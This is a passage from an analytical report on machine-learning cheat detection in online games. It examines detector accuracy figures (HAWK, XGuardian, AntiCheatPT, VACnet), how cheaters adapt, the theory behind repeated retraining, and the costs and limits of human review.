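The rows can't be read as a ranking because the detectors score different things (a player, a kill or a fight) and each team chose its own threshold. HAWK's most cautious published setting for aimbots caught 35% of cheaters and flagged 3% of honest players, while its most aggressive caught 89% and flagged 64%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less useful for comparison. XGuardian reports 84.1% accuracy on HAWK's aimbot data, 12.5 points above HAWK, but the comparison uses a HAWK setting chosen for high recall. HAWK's most cautious setting scores 90.6% on HAWK's own test, where a detector that flagged nobody would score 90.2%.

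The XGuardian paper says the system would reduce the false positive rate from 10.1%, the rate of the partner platform's existing system, to 5.9%, so staff would have fewer wrongly flagged players to review. But the 5.9% uses the unusual definition mentioned in the first section. By the usual definition, XGuardian's rate is also about 10%, so if the platform's figure uses that definition, there would be no reduction. XGuardian would still catch more cheaters, about 76% compared with 47.5%.

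Dhinge and colleagues prefer YAACS to a simple decision tree because false accusations are so harmful, and the tree flagged 2.7% of honest cases. But the tree caught 92.5% of cheating cases, while YAACS caught only 61%. If 1% of cases involved cheating, 26% of the cases the tree flagged would be cheating, compared with 39% for YAACS. They also conclude that a detector needs to see play unfold over time, since their sequence models flagged nothing when given a single tick. The tree's results contradict this, because they call it a single-shot model. Its score may be high because inputs such as the kill-death ratio barely change during a match. If moments from one match were in both the training and the test data, the tree could have learned to recognise the match.

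Studios can detect cheaters more accurately by combining scores from many kills, as Loo and colleagues recommend. If AntiCheatPT's errors were independent from one kill to the next, an honest player with 20 kills would have a 48% chance of at least one wrong flag but only about a one in 3,000 chance of five or more, while almost every cheater with 20 kills would be flagged at least five times. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because an excellent player is likely to look suspicious in kill after kill. Combining kills therefore removes random mistakes but not those that depend on skill.

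### Cheaters whom nobody had caught

The labels in these studies are also uncertain, because somebody has to decide who was cheating. Loo and colleagues checked a sample of matches by hand and found that Valve's official bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters they could identify. They then reviewed all 317 matches that contained a banned player and labelled someone a cheater only if the evidence was beyond reasonable doubt. This standard protects honest players from being mislabelled, but it also means the most cautious cheaters count as honest.

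HAWK's labels came from bans by the platform that supplied the matches, and the researchers collected them again 65 days later. HAWK had flagged 78% of the cheaters labelled at the first date, but only 436 (44%) of the 999 players labelled afterwards. Some of the later labels may be for other kinds of cheating. Even so, HAWK did much worse on players whom the platform had also been slow to catch, and recall measured only on early bans would not show this.

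Some of the players HAWK appeared to have flagged by mistake were cheating. Three experts reviewed 60 randomly chosen players whom HAWK had flagged but the platform still considered honest. They suspected 12 of using aimbots or wallhacks, and the platform confirmed and banned all 12. Extrapolating from this sample and including later bans would raise HAWK's precision on the validation data (the set used to tune it) from 24% to about 38% for aimbots and from 32% to about 53% for wallhacks. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 30 players per cheat type, and the experts knew that HAWK had flagged everyone they reviewed.

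The experts thought another 15 of the 60 were boosting, meaning a stronger player had used the account to raise its rank. Boosting looks much like cheating because the account's results suddenly exceed their usual level. The platform could not prove the boosting and banned none of the 15.

### New games, new cheats and later dates

As in the tests on social media posts, a random split takes the test cases from the same weeks as the training cases. In cheat detection, the two sets usually share the same game version and the same cheats as well. A random split can also put one player's matches in both sets, so that the detector scores higher by recognising that player's habits, which would not help it judge anyone else.

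XGuardian, a detector presented as able to carry over to other games, reached 88.9% accuracy on CS2, 84.1% on CS:GO and 81.6% on Farlight 84, a mobile battle royale. But it was retrained on each game's own data, so the results show that the method can work in several games, not that a detector trained on one game works in another. Unlike the toxic chat detectors in Ubisoft's experiment, XGuardian was not tested on games it had not seen.

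The Farlight 84 result may also be too favourable. The cheaters' 6,504 kills are split into sets of 2,601, 1,951 and 1,952, almost exactly 40%, 30% and 30%, and the honest players' kills are split in the same proportions. Splitting by match or player would rarely give such exact proportions, so the researchers probably split individual kills. The three sets contain 64, 64 and 66 cheaters, probably mostly the same people. For CS2 the researchers split whole matches at random, which is better but still mixes dates and cheats across the sets.

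The closest XGuardian came to a test on disguised cheating used 22 cheaters who were within 10% of the honest average on at least one feature. It detected 18 of them, but the sample is so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. No cheater was that close to the average on more than one feature, and none had faced XGuardian before, so they were not adapting their play to evade it.

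HAWK's developers tested for change over time using 16 days of aimbot data. That period included a mass ban, after which sellers usually update their cheats within days. The developers grouped the matches by date and trained on different numbers of groups, and the scores stayed within a small range. That is encouraging, but 16 days is short. The labels also came from the platform's own bans, so if an updated cheat had evaded the platform's detection, its users would have been labelled as honest players and missing them would not have lowered HAWK's score. The developers did not test HAWK on another game.

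HAWK's results also suggest that performance can be unstable even within one dataset. With a threshold chosen to catch at least 80% of wallhack users in the validation data, HAWK caught only 57% in the test data, although most other settings held up much better. This may be partly because the validation data were too easy. One component classified all 9,712 validation players correctly but missed 27% of the wallhack users in the test data, a pattern that usually means a model has already seen the validation cases.

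AntiCheatPT split its data by match, so no match appeared in both training and testing, but a player with several matches could. It did not test on another game or on later matches. Dhinge and colleagues varied the sequence length and model design, but not the game, the cheat or the date. The HAWK, XGuardian and AntiCheatPT datasets do not record which cheat program a player used, so those teams could not reserve one program for testing. Testing on unseen players is easier, and Dhinge and colleagues mention an earlier CS:GO study in which a model detected unfair play by players who were not in its training data.

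### When honest players change

A behavioural detector can also lose accuracy when honest players improve, even if cheaters do nothing new. Suppose a studio sets its threshold to flag 1% of honest players. Over the next year, honest players improve by a quarter of a standard deviation, perhaps because they practise more or buy better mice. The same threshold will then flag 1.9% of them. In the game with 10,000 cheaters, if the detector still catches 60% of the cheaters, the number of honest players flagged rises from 9,900 to about 18,800 and precision drops from 38% to 24%. The studio might mistake the extra flags for an increase in cheating.

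Patches can harm a cheat detector more than a gradual rise in skill does. HAWK's developers could not compare it with BotScreen, an aimbot detector published in 2023, because BotScreen's creators confirmed that it did not work with the current version of CS:GO after several major patches. HAWK has a similar problem with CS2, whose match recordings lack some of the data it needs, such as whether an opponent was in sight.

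Design choices affect how much a detector depends on the current version of a game:

- AntiCheatPT's input has one slot for each of 15 maps, so it cannot represent a new map. The researchers also noticed that cheaters preferred some maps, so the model may have learned to treat kills there as more suspicious.
- XGuardian's input includes the point in the match at which each kill happened. Without it, accuracy falls from 88.9% to 80.1%. The researchers think it helps because some cheaters start cheating late in a match, but a patch that shortened matches would change this input for everyone.
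- XGuardian's window of about 1.5 seconds suits CS2, where a kill takes about half a second on average. A game or patch that gives players more health would push part of each fight outside the window.

Players also move their aim differently with a mouse, a controller and a touchscreen. Many shooting games give controller users built-in aiming help, which a detector trained on mouse users could misclassify as a mild aimbot. XGuardian's lower accuracy on Farlight 84 might partly be due to touchscreen play, although its developers attribute it to recordings with about half as many measurements per second as CS2's.

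These examples show how honest play could mislead a detector, but not how much accuracy it would lose in practice. To measure that, someone would have to run one detector unchanged through many months of patches and check its flags by hand. Retraining could correct for such changes, and Valve has retrained VACnet, its behavioural detector for Counter-Strike.

### The market that adapts to detection

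Some cheat sellers charge enough to pay for repairing their cheats after detection. Parreno reports that Elocarry, a seller that Activision confronted in August 2026, asked up to £79.99 a quarter for its Call of Duty cheats.

According to TechSpot, the middle estimate in Intorqa's study of the cheat market, which Activision cited in its September 2026 report, is about $8.5 billion a year. Subscriptions to cheats for 15 popular games account for about $3.5 billion of this. Other products and services, including account trading, boosting and spoofers, which disguise a banned computer, account for at least $5 billion. SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) notes that the total would exceed the $5.1 billion that esports was expected to earn in 2026, including betting.

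The subscription figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. At $50 a month, $3.5 billion would require about 5.8 million people subscribing all year, but the highest estimate by Collins and colleagues for Western sites was 174,000 buyers a month. Intorqa's own count of 413,000 banned players a month across 15 games would be at most about 7% of those subscribers. Detection could be that weak, or the $3.5 billion estimate could be too high.

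Intorqa and Activision both benefit from a large market estimate. Intorqa offers game developers a platform for understanding and anticipating cheating, according to the notes for a podcast on Zencastr. Activision published its report about a month before the launch of Modern Warfare 4 and used it to present its own anti-cheat work, including more than 70,000 new hardware bans in August. A huge, organised cheat market makes these results look more impressive and helps to explain why cheaters remain. Activision's counts of its own actions are more reliable than the market estimate, but they do not show how many people stopped cheating.

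According to the HAWK paper by Zhang and colleagues, studio staff sometimes tolerate cheaters who bring in money in the short term, then ban many at once when complaints rise.

A studio could compare players with their own past, which would be fairer to excellent players than comparing them with the average, but the trade in accounts makes this less reliable. Activision says that bans have created heavy demand for stolen accounts, old accounts and accounts ready for ranked play. An account that changes hands keeps the history of its previous owner's play, so a sudden improvement could mean a cheat, a booster or a new owner.

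## Does periodic retraining keep up?

Retraining can restore a cheat detector's accuracy within hours, but the gain lasts only until cheaters adapt. Valve said in 2018 that juries of Counter-Strike players usually convicted 80% to 95% of the people its detector reported, and nearly all of them just after retraining. It has published no such figures for the current game. In theory, repeated retraining settles down only if people react weakly enough to each new version of the detector. In practice, retraining also depends on correct labels for the cheats that the current detector misses.

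### How Valve's loop worked in 2018

Valve expected any fixed rule to fail. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Counter-Strike*, a Valve account on Reddit said that cheat developers look for the limits of a hard-coded test and stay just outside them. The account proposed a classifier that Valve would retrain continuously, and said an early version was already running.

Its training data came from Overwatch, a jury system Valve had run in CS:GO since 2012. Trusted players watched anonymised recordings of eight rounds and voted on whether the suspect was cheating. A statistical model calculated confidence from the votes, and a conviction needed about 99.8%, according to *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, the game-hosting company Edgegap's summary of a talk by Valve programmer John McDonald.

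The detector, VACnet, and the jury formed a loop:

1. For each shot, VACnet received the changes in the player's aim from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result.
2. It took 140 shots from an eight-round window and estimated how likely a jury was to convict the player.
3. It sent the most suspicious players to Overwatch, where jurors also judged players whom others had reported.
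4. Valve added the verdicts to the training data for the next training run, which took about six hours.

VACnet needed about four minutes of computation for each of some 600,000 matches a day. That was enough to keep about 1,700 processors busy, and Valve bought twice that many, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*.

Jurors convicted in 80% to 95% of the cases that VACnet submitted, compared with 15% to 30% of those that players submitted. McDonald told PC Gamer that VACnet's conviction rate could approach 100% for a short time after Valve retrained it to spot a new cheat, until cheaters adapted. When Valve quietly extended VACnet to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate there was 99% "for a while".

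These conviction rates measure precision. VACnet could flag only the cases it was most confident about, so a high rate does not show how many cheaters it missed. McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheats were still hard to detect. Valve had started with aimbots because they leave traces at a known moment, when the player shoots.

Besides adaptation, bans may also have contributed to the fall in the rate after each retraining, because they lower the base rate of cheating. If bans cut the number of cheaters in a game of a million players from 10,000 to 2,000, a detector that had been right in about 95% of the cases it flagged would be right in only about 80%, even if nobody changed how they cheat. The 99% in the new mode could partly reflect the presence of many cheaters whom VACnet had not yet had a chance to catch.

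In the summary of his talk, *Robocalypse Now*, McDonald (2018) went further, saying that regular retraining detected new cheating behaviour within hours and that certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. The summary gives no method for either figure. Six hours is also only the computing time, since VACnet could not learn a new cheat until jurors had seen enough examples of it and convicted the people using it.

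### VACnet in Counter-Strike 2

Valve replaced CS:GO with CS2 in September 2023 and left out the public jury. The new game could cancel a match as soon as it detected a cheater. CSDB's *Is CS2 Anti-Cheat Better Than CS:GO's?* reports that Valve restored match review in April 2024, but only for "trusted partners". Valve began testing a new version of VACnet on a limited set of matches in August 2024, according to Dust2.in's *VacNet 3.0 rolled out for initial testing*.

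By May 2026 the game was attributing some bans to VACnet, according to Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system*. This suggests that the detector now triggers bans itself, whereas in 2018 it only chose cases for jurors. Valve had reversed wrong bans twice the previous winter. After the second episode, PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported dozens of complaints, while Valve referred to a "small number" of users. Valve did not say whether VACnet or its older signature scanner had made the mistakes.

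On July 29, 2026, Valve fixed a bug that had let some players avoid processing by VACnet. Retraining could not have solved this, because VACnet never scored those players' matches. rdy.gg's *vacnet update detects rage hackers and patches exploit* reports a surge of cheating in Premier, the main ranked mode, before the fix and a wave of bans after it. One cheat seller told the site that without a new exploit, "this might be the end for ragehacking in Premier". Ragehacking means cheating openly, with no attempt to look human. The seller said his least intrusive cheats still worked.

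Two weeks later Valve invited a few players to test a successor to Overwatch. Their verdicts serve as training data for VACnet and do not punish anyone directly, as Понікарчик (2026) reports in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*. The testers now watch short scenes that the system has marked as suspicious, instead of long stretches of a match, and answer four questions about each, according to PC Guru's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). They look for things such as aiming aids, wallhacks, scripted jumping and signs that a bot is playing.

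Open cheating seems to have become much rarer since then. *Читеры в панике* ("Cheaters in a panic"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in October sellers were advising customers to stay out of Premier after Valve strengthened its anti-cheat system. By early December, cheaters had almost disappeared, or at least the blatant ones, who had once appeared in every third match, according to GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie*.

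The order of events is consistent with new labels improving VACnet, but also with an effect from the July bug fix or some unannounced change. CSDB points out that Valve publishes no ban counts, detection rates or false positive rates, so outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart. They also cannot tell how many of the blatant cheaters stopped and how many switched to subtler settings.

### When does repeated retraining settle?

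A detector that changes the behaviour it is supposed to recognise is an example of what Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call performativity. Their theory describes a model by its parameters θ and the data that people produce in response to that model by D(θ). Retraining means choosing the parameters that fit the latest data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ)

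The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If this process reaches parameters that are already the best fit to the data they provoke, further retraining changes nothing, and the model is called performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on such a point if:

ε < γ / β

- ε is how strongly the data react. When the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε on average.
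- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or the least amount by which it curves upwards around its lowest point.

A one-unit change in the parameters moves the data by up to ε, which moves the best parameters by up to εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining makes a smaller correction than the one before, and the corrections shrink toward zero.

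Suppose a detector learns one number, the typical reaction time of an aimbot. Without a detector, aimbots react in 100 milliseconds, and sellers add ε milliseconds for every millisecond in the detector's estimate. With a squared loss, β and γ can both be 1, so the condition is ε < 1. If ε is 0.5, retraining moves the estimate from 100 to 150, 175 and 187.5, and it settles at 200. If ε is 1.2, the estimate goes from 100 to 220 and 364 and keeps growing.

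The detector in the first case is stable at 200 milliseconds, but it may be of little use there because the aimbots react about as fast as a quick honest player. Stability means only that retraining on current data brings no improvement. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) compares stability with performative optimality, which means having the lowest possible loss on the data that results from deploying the model. An optimal model is never worse than a stable one and may be much better. To find an optimal model, a studio must anticipate how people will react to it, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.

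Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Strong convexity is a problem for detectors such as VACnet because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data change smoothly with the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This assumption is also more realistic for games, since a cheater cares whether the detector flags them, not how its parameters have changed.

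Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Podimata explains that performative prediction assumes the data change smoothly and does not model what people want, whereas strategic classification derives their reactions from their gains and costs.

### Retraining that goes round in circles

The worked example of strategic classification shows what can happen when the convergence conditions do not hold. Cheaters' original scores lie between 0.7 and 1.0, and honest players' lie between 0 and 0.75. A cheater will lower their score by up to 0.2 to escape a flag, while honest players do not adapt. The studio retrains repeatedly, each time choosing the threshold that minimizes the share of cheaters missed plus the share of honest players flagged on the latest data. Cheaters who adapt lower their scores to just below the threshold, within 0.01 of it.

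| Retraining | New threshold | Cheaters caught after adapting | Honest players flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 17% | 0% |
| 1st | 0.70 | 33% | 7% |
| 8th | 0.63 | 57% | 16% |
| 14th | 0.57 | 77% | 24% |
| 15th | 0.75 | 17% | 0% |

At first, each retraining places the threshold just below the latest cluster of disguised cheaters, who then move a little lower. The lower thresholds catch more cheaters but also flag more honest players. By the 14th retraining, only 23% of cheaters are still in the cluster, and the studio can reduce its errors on the current data by ignoring them and raising the threshold to 0.75. The cheaters who had given up on disguise can now use it again, and the cycle starts over.

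Counting errors this way gives a loss that is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. No threshold is stable in this example, because the cheaters' response to any threshold gives the studio a reason to choose another. A studio that anticipated the response and cared equally about both shares would set the threshold at 0.50 and leave it there. That would catch every cheater but also flag a third of honest players, which no real studio would accept.

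*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) studies the same kind of feedback with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than average spread through a population. In its lending example, banks choose between a moderate and a strict rule for accepting applicants. Good applicants can pay to improve their applications or leave them alone, and bad applicants can fake theirs at a low cost or really improve at a higher cost.

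When the moderate rule cannot recognise fakes and half the applicants are good, every starting mix the researchers tried ends with all banks strict, all good applicants paying to look better, and all bad applicants faking. The banks then classify everyone correctly, but only because the good applicants pay.

A second outcome is possible when good applicants are common. All banks stay moderate, good applicants pay nothing, and bad applicants fake and get accepted. This state is stable if:

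share of good applicants > λ / (λ + ρ)

Here λ is a bank's loss on a bad loan and ρ is its gain on a good one. If the model carried over to a game in which 99% of players are honest, a lenient rule with widespread disguise would be stable unless the studio lost more than 99 times as much by missing a cheater as it gained by keeping an honest player.

Couto and colleagues also find that faster retraining can let gaming by unqualified people prevail. One example from their equations starts with 85% good applicants and an even mix of all strategies, with λ at 50 and ρ at 10. If banks and applicants adapt equally fast, the banks end up strict. If banks adapt 100 times as fast, they relax while fakes are still fairly rare, good applicants stop paying, and the moderate rule stays even after every bad applicant has started faking.

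The same could happen to a studio that loosens its detector after a quiet month. However, the model has no data from real applicants, and its banks choose between fixed rules instead of training a classifier. The result is a reason to be careful about loosening a detector quickly, but it doesn't show that slow retraining is better against a new cheat. When the researchers gave the moderate banks a perfect test for fakes, 96% of starting mixes ended with moderate banks and bad applicants who really improved, so a better detector mattered more than the pace of retraining.

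### Late labels

Retraining on a new cheat can't begin until someone has identified players using it. If sellers release a new version every U days, and the studio needs L days to label enough cases and retrain, a detector that fails on each new version is out of date for L/U of the time (or all of it, if L is larger than U). With a three-day delay, that is 10% of the time for monthly updates and 43% for weekly updates. With a two-week delay and weekly updates, the detector is always out of date. Cutting the training run from six hours to one would shorten the delay by only five hours.

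A studio may delay bans so that cheat sellers do not learn what it has recognised, and this makes U longer. But if the studio also waits until the ban to label its cases, L grows too. It can avoid this by labelling a cheater for training at once and banning them later.

Late labels can also be wrong. CSDB's *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?* notes that a cheat nobody has detected doesn't appear in any dataset. Its users are labeled as honest players, so a detector trained on that data learns to treat their play as normal. For example, HAWK's first set of labels missed 999 cheaters.

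### Blind spots

A studio that labels only what its detector flags will mostly learn more about cheats it can already find. Suppose two cheats have 5,000 users each, and the detector flags 90% of one group and 5% of the other. Reviewers will confirm 4,500 users of the first cheat and 250 of the second, so the next version trains on 18 times as many examples of the cheat that was already easy to catch.

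Valve limited this problem in 2018 by keeping player reports as a second source of cases. VACnet could learn to detect a new kind of cheating if players reported it and jurors convicted. That would not help with cheats that players also miss, such as a carefully used wallhack. The jury's strict standard adds another bias, because VACnet learned to predict convictions. When jurors suspected a subtle cheater but could not convict, VACnet learned to let such play pass.

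The 2026 labelling test may be narrower than the old jury. If testers see only scenes that VACnet has already marked as suspicious, their answers can correct its false positives but reveal few of the cheaters it misses. Adding randomly chosen players would fix this but would take a lot of reviewing. If 1% of players cheat, reviewers who watched 1,000 random players would find only about 10 cheaters, even if they recognised every one.

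### Old cheats that return

When a studio trains only on recent cases, its detector can lose the ability to recognise older cheats, as happens at the 15th retraining in the worked example above. If the studio had pooled the data from all rounds so far, it would have had no reason to raise the threshold back to 0.75. That would have missed about 48% of the cheaters in the training data, while keeping the threshold low would have flagged about 25% of honest players.

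Old cheats can take little work to revive. About three-quarters of CS:GO's code came unchanged from Half-Life 2, and McDonald estimated that a cheat written for that game in 2005 would work in CS:GO after five to ten minutes of changes, according to Edgegap. Valve told PC Gamer that such cheats would be trivial to detect. That is plausible for a scanner with a list of known signatures, but a behavioural detector can detect only what is still in its training data.

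Keeping every old case also causes problems, because patches and rule changes make some of them misleading. A studio can keep old violations that still count as violations and replace old examples of honest behaviour, but somebody has to check which cases to keep after each large change.

### Hostile reports

Players can also introduce false labels. In Sportskeeda's *CS2 gets plagued with cheaters, players call for VAC overhaul*, one CS2 player said they had received an eight-day penalty for griefing (deliberately spoiling a match) after a group of five reported them together. The account comes only from the punished player. If a studio used such reports as labels, a group could train the detector to flag an innocent player's habits as suspicious.

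Player reports would make poor training labels even if no one filed them maliciously. Valve's jurors convicted in only 15% to 30% of the cases that players submitted, so a detector trained directly on reports would learn mostly from unproven accusations. The 2018 loop used reports only to choose cases and took its labels from the verdicts. CSDB notes that Valve still does not issue VAC bans based on reports alone. Cheaters could try to become jurors instead, which may be one reason Valve invited only a few testers in 2026.

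### A fixed schedule or an alarm?

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of the model's mistakes and how the model is likely to perform in future. Few researchers have studied the problem directly. The usual approach is to test for changes in the data and retrain when the change is large, which ignores the costs of retraining and of keeping the current model.

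For slow, steady drift such as new slang, a fixed schedule works well and is easy to calculate. If retraining costs R and the daily cost of errors rises by a each day after it, the average cost per day of retraining every T days is:

R / T + a × T / 2

The average daily cost of retraining and errors is lowest when the retraining interval is T = √(2R / a), where R is the cost of each retraining and a is the amount by which the daily cost of errors rises each day after it. If labelling, training and testing cost $20,000, and the daily cost of errors rises by $100 each day, the best interval is 20 days. If the detector goes out of date four times as fast, the best interval halves to 10 days. Small misjudgements matter little, since retraining every 25 days instead of every 20 would raise the average cost by only 2.5%.

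Cheat updates are sudden, which makes an alarm more attractive. Suppose a new cheat arrives every 40 days and costs the studio $2,000 a day until the studio retrains its detector. Over those 40 days, a 20-day schedule costs $40,000 for two retrainings and leaves the cheat undetected for 10 days on average, for a total of $60,000. If an alarm instead triggers one retraining three days after the cheat arrives, the total is $26,000. The alarm would still be cheaper if one false alarm triggered an extra retraining in that time, but not if two did.

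It is hard to find a signal that gives few false alarms. A test for changes in all players' behaviour would react far more to a patch than to a cheat update, because a patch can affect everyone while a cheat update affects at most the 1% who cheat. A drop in flags doesn't show whether cheaters have left or learned to hide. The conviction rate doesn't help much either, because cheaters who evade the detector never become cases.

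A studio with a second source of cases, such as player reports, has a better signal of when to retrain. It can track the share of cheaters convicted after player reports that its detector missed, and retrain when that share rises. Some warnings need no statistics, because the studio knows when its own patches come out and many cheat sellers announce on their status pages when a product is working again.

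## What does human review add, and what does it cost?

Human reviewers label the data needed for retraining, decide penalties, measure a detector's errors and hear appeals. Review helps most with penalties, because checking flagged players can make wrongful bans rare even when the detector is wrong almost half the time. It is much less useful for estimating how many cheaters a detector misses, because cheaters are so rare among unflagged players. Reviewers also disagree, get tired and suffer from reading abuse all day, and no large studio has enough of them to check everything.

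### Deciding penalties

In the example game, 10,000 of the 1,000,000 daily players cheat, and the detector's recall has fallen to 60%. Every day it flags 6,000 cheaters and 4,950 honest players. The table shows what happens if reviewers check every flagged player before the studio bans anyone. The reviewers' error rates are made up.

| How the studio decides | Cheaters banned | Honest players banned | Precision |
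|---|---|---|---|
| Bans everyone flagged | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% |
| Reviewers uphold 95% of correct flags and 2% of wrong ones | 5,700 | 99 | 98% |
| Reviewers uphold 95% of correct flags and 12.5% of wrong ones | 5,700 | 619 | 90% |

The last row may be more realistic for subtle cheats, because the experienced players who reviewed two of XGuardian's false positives got one of eight verdicts wrong.

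Reviewing flagged players improves precision but cannot improve recall. The reviewers never see the 4,000 cheaters the detector missed, and they clear 300 of the cheaters it caught, so recall drops from 60% to 57%.

A member of Activision's anti-cheat team could review about 700 replay clips a day, according to Activision's *RICOCHET*, a progress report from November 2023. At that speed, checking one clip for each of the 10,950 flagged players would take 16 reviewers a day. Open cheating may be obvious from a single clip, but a careful wallhack user may show no clear sign of cheating for many rounds. If each player required ten clips, the studio would need about 156 reviewers a day.

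### What moderators managed to review in Call of Duty

A study of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II by Kocielnik and colleagues, which Activision sponsored and partly staffed, found that moderators reviewed only about 14% of reports in one week of February 2023. About 8% of the reviewed reports needed action, so moderators went through 12 or 13 reports for each one that led to a penalty.

If the unreviewed reports had been as likely to need action as the reviewed ones, moderators would have missed about six actionable reports for each one they dealt with. The true number is probably lower, since the share needing action fell as moderators reviewed more reports during the week. Several reports can also concern the same player.

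Review also takes time. The researchers measured the days between the first report about a player and the moderators' decision, separately for cheating, offensive text chat, offensive names and other offences. They single out text chat for its significant delay. Some delay comes from reading cases by hand, and some can come from waiting for enough evidence to act. The measurement leaves out the large majority of reports, which moderators never reviewed.

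During a delay, the offender keeps playing in other people's matches. The researchers looked at the previous week of play for players who were reported and penalised on March 26, 2023. About 200 of them had each had more than 500 teammates that week, or over 70 a day. The average number of reports about these teammates rose from 0.42 before they met the offender to 0.65 afterwards. That could mean disruptive behaviour spreads, but the comparison has no group of similar players who never met an offender, so other causes could explain part of the rise.

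Kocielnik and colleagues also cite experiments in schools and on social media in which late punishment worked less well than prompt punishment. Even an accurate review process can therefore do less good if it is slow.

### Labelling new behaviour

Activision's reviewers, like Valve's Overwatch jurors, label new behaviour while checking suspects. The company said it had enlarged the group that watches clips by hand, and that this work was "providing further training for AI systems", according to *Call of Duty devs admit Ricochet anticheat did not hit the mark*. The reviewers start with clips its detections have flagged, so their labels probably have the same kind of gaps as VACnet's.

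Using the same reviews to decide bans and train the detector saves money but can make the labels less accurate. A reviewer should be almost certain before banning someone, but a label that is probably right is still useful for training. If a studio used only bans as labels, its detector would be trained to treat the suspected boosters in the HAWK review, whom the platform did not ban, as normal players. For each case, reviewers could instead record separately whether they think the player broke the rules and whether the evidence is strong enough to punish them.

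Studios can reduce reviewers' work through active learning, in which the detector handles the obvious cases automatically and people review only those it classifies with low confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this partly to spare moderators from reading so much abuse. Blind spots remain because the detector can misclassify a new cheat with high confidence, and that case would not reach a reviewer.

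### Measuring what the detector misses

Measuring precision takes fairly few reviews. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen players from the 10,950 flagged and judge them correctly, they will find that about 55% are cheating, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the cheaters whom the detector did not flag. In the example there are 4,000 of them among 989,050 unflagged players, or about one in 247. Reviewers who check 10,000 unflagged players at random will find about 40. The studio can then estimate the total:

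missed cheaters = (cheaters found / players checked) × unflagged players

recall = cheaters caught / (cheaters caught + missed cheaters)

If reviewers find 40 cheaters in the sample, the estimate is about 3,960 missed cheaters and a recall of about 60%. Chance alone can raise or lower the number found by about 12, so the true number of missed cheaters could be between about 2,700 and 5,200, and recall between 54% and 69%. At ten clips per player and 700 clips a day, this estimate would take one reviewer about 143 working days.

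An audit of this size would easily reveal a drop in recall from 90% to 60%, because the number of missed cheaters in the sample would rise from about 10 to about 40. A drop from 60% to 50% would raise that number only from about 40 to about 50, which could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop, the studio would have to check about 70,000 players in each audit.

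Checking mostly players who score just below the threshold is of limited help in estimating recall. Suppose half of the missed cheaters are among the 20,000 unflagged players with the highest scores. The most efficient plan would still assign that group only about 1,200 of the 10,000 checks, because the main uncertainty is how many cheaters are among the other unflagged players. This plan would narrow the range for recall to 55–67%.

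These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. If they mistook just 0.2% of the honest players in the sample for cheaters, they would report 60 missed cheaters instead of 40, and the studio would estimate recall at 50%. If they recognised only half of the cheaters they saw, they would report 20, and the estimate would be 75%. Reviewers are more likely to overlook the most careful cheaters, and overlooking them makes the detector look better than it is.

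Chat is easier to audit. If 2.4% of messages are toxic, the rate Fuchs and colleagues found on Twitch, and a detector has 60% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, about one in every 100 unflagged messages would be toxic. Checking 10,000 unflagged messages would put recall between about 56% and 65%, and reading a short message takes far less time than watching several clips.

Published success rates often leave out the cheaters that random checks would find. Activision said it was catching 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in during the Black Ops 7 beta, according to Wccftech's *Activision Says It Is Catching “97% of Cheaters”*. Unless Activision estimated how many cheaters it never found, the 97% measures how quickly it caught the ones it did find, not recall.

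### Reviewers disagree

Kocielnik and colleagues looked for disagreement by checking whether players whom moderators had cleared were penalized later. Among players whose chat moderators judged acceptable between March 1 and 7, 2023, 14.7% received a penalty for toxic chat later that month. For usernames, the figure was 2.5%.

The researchers say these changes may mean that different moderators judged the same behaviour differently, that the first moderator overlooked something, or that the player behaved worse later. The last explanation is much more plausible for chat than for names, since players write new messages every day but usually keep the same name. The 2.5% for names is therefore probably closer to a measure of inconsistent verdicts, although it leaves out bad names that moderators cleared every time.

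Moderators' first verdicts on players' chat did little to predict who would be penalized next. In the following month, 16.3% of punished players received another chat penalty, which was not very different from the rate among cleared players. This does not prove that many first verdicts were wrong, because some punished players lost access to chat features, and the punishment may have persuaded others to stop.

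People also disagree when they label messages under controlled conditions, as the raters of Twitch messages did for Fuchs and colleagues. A studio can partly address this by asking several reviewers. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time, at three times the cost. But reviewers often make the same mistake for the same reason, such as when none of them knows a new piece of slang or when an honest player aims like a machine. A majority vote doesn't correct these shared mistakes.

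### Reviewers get tired

Studios usually treat human verdicts as correct when they evaluate a detector, but people's accuracy can fall during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people in an image-labelling project passed its attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine cases don't establish how common such declines are.

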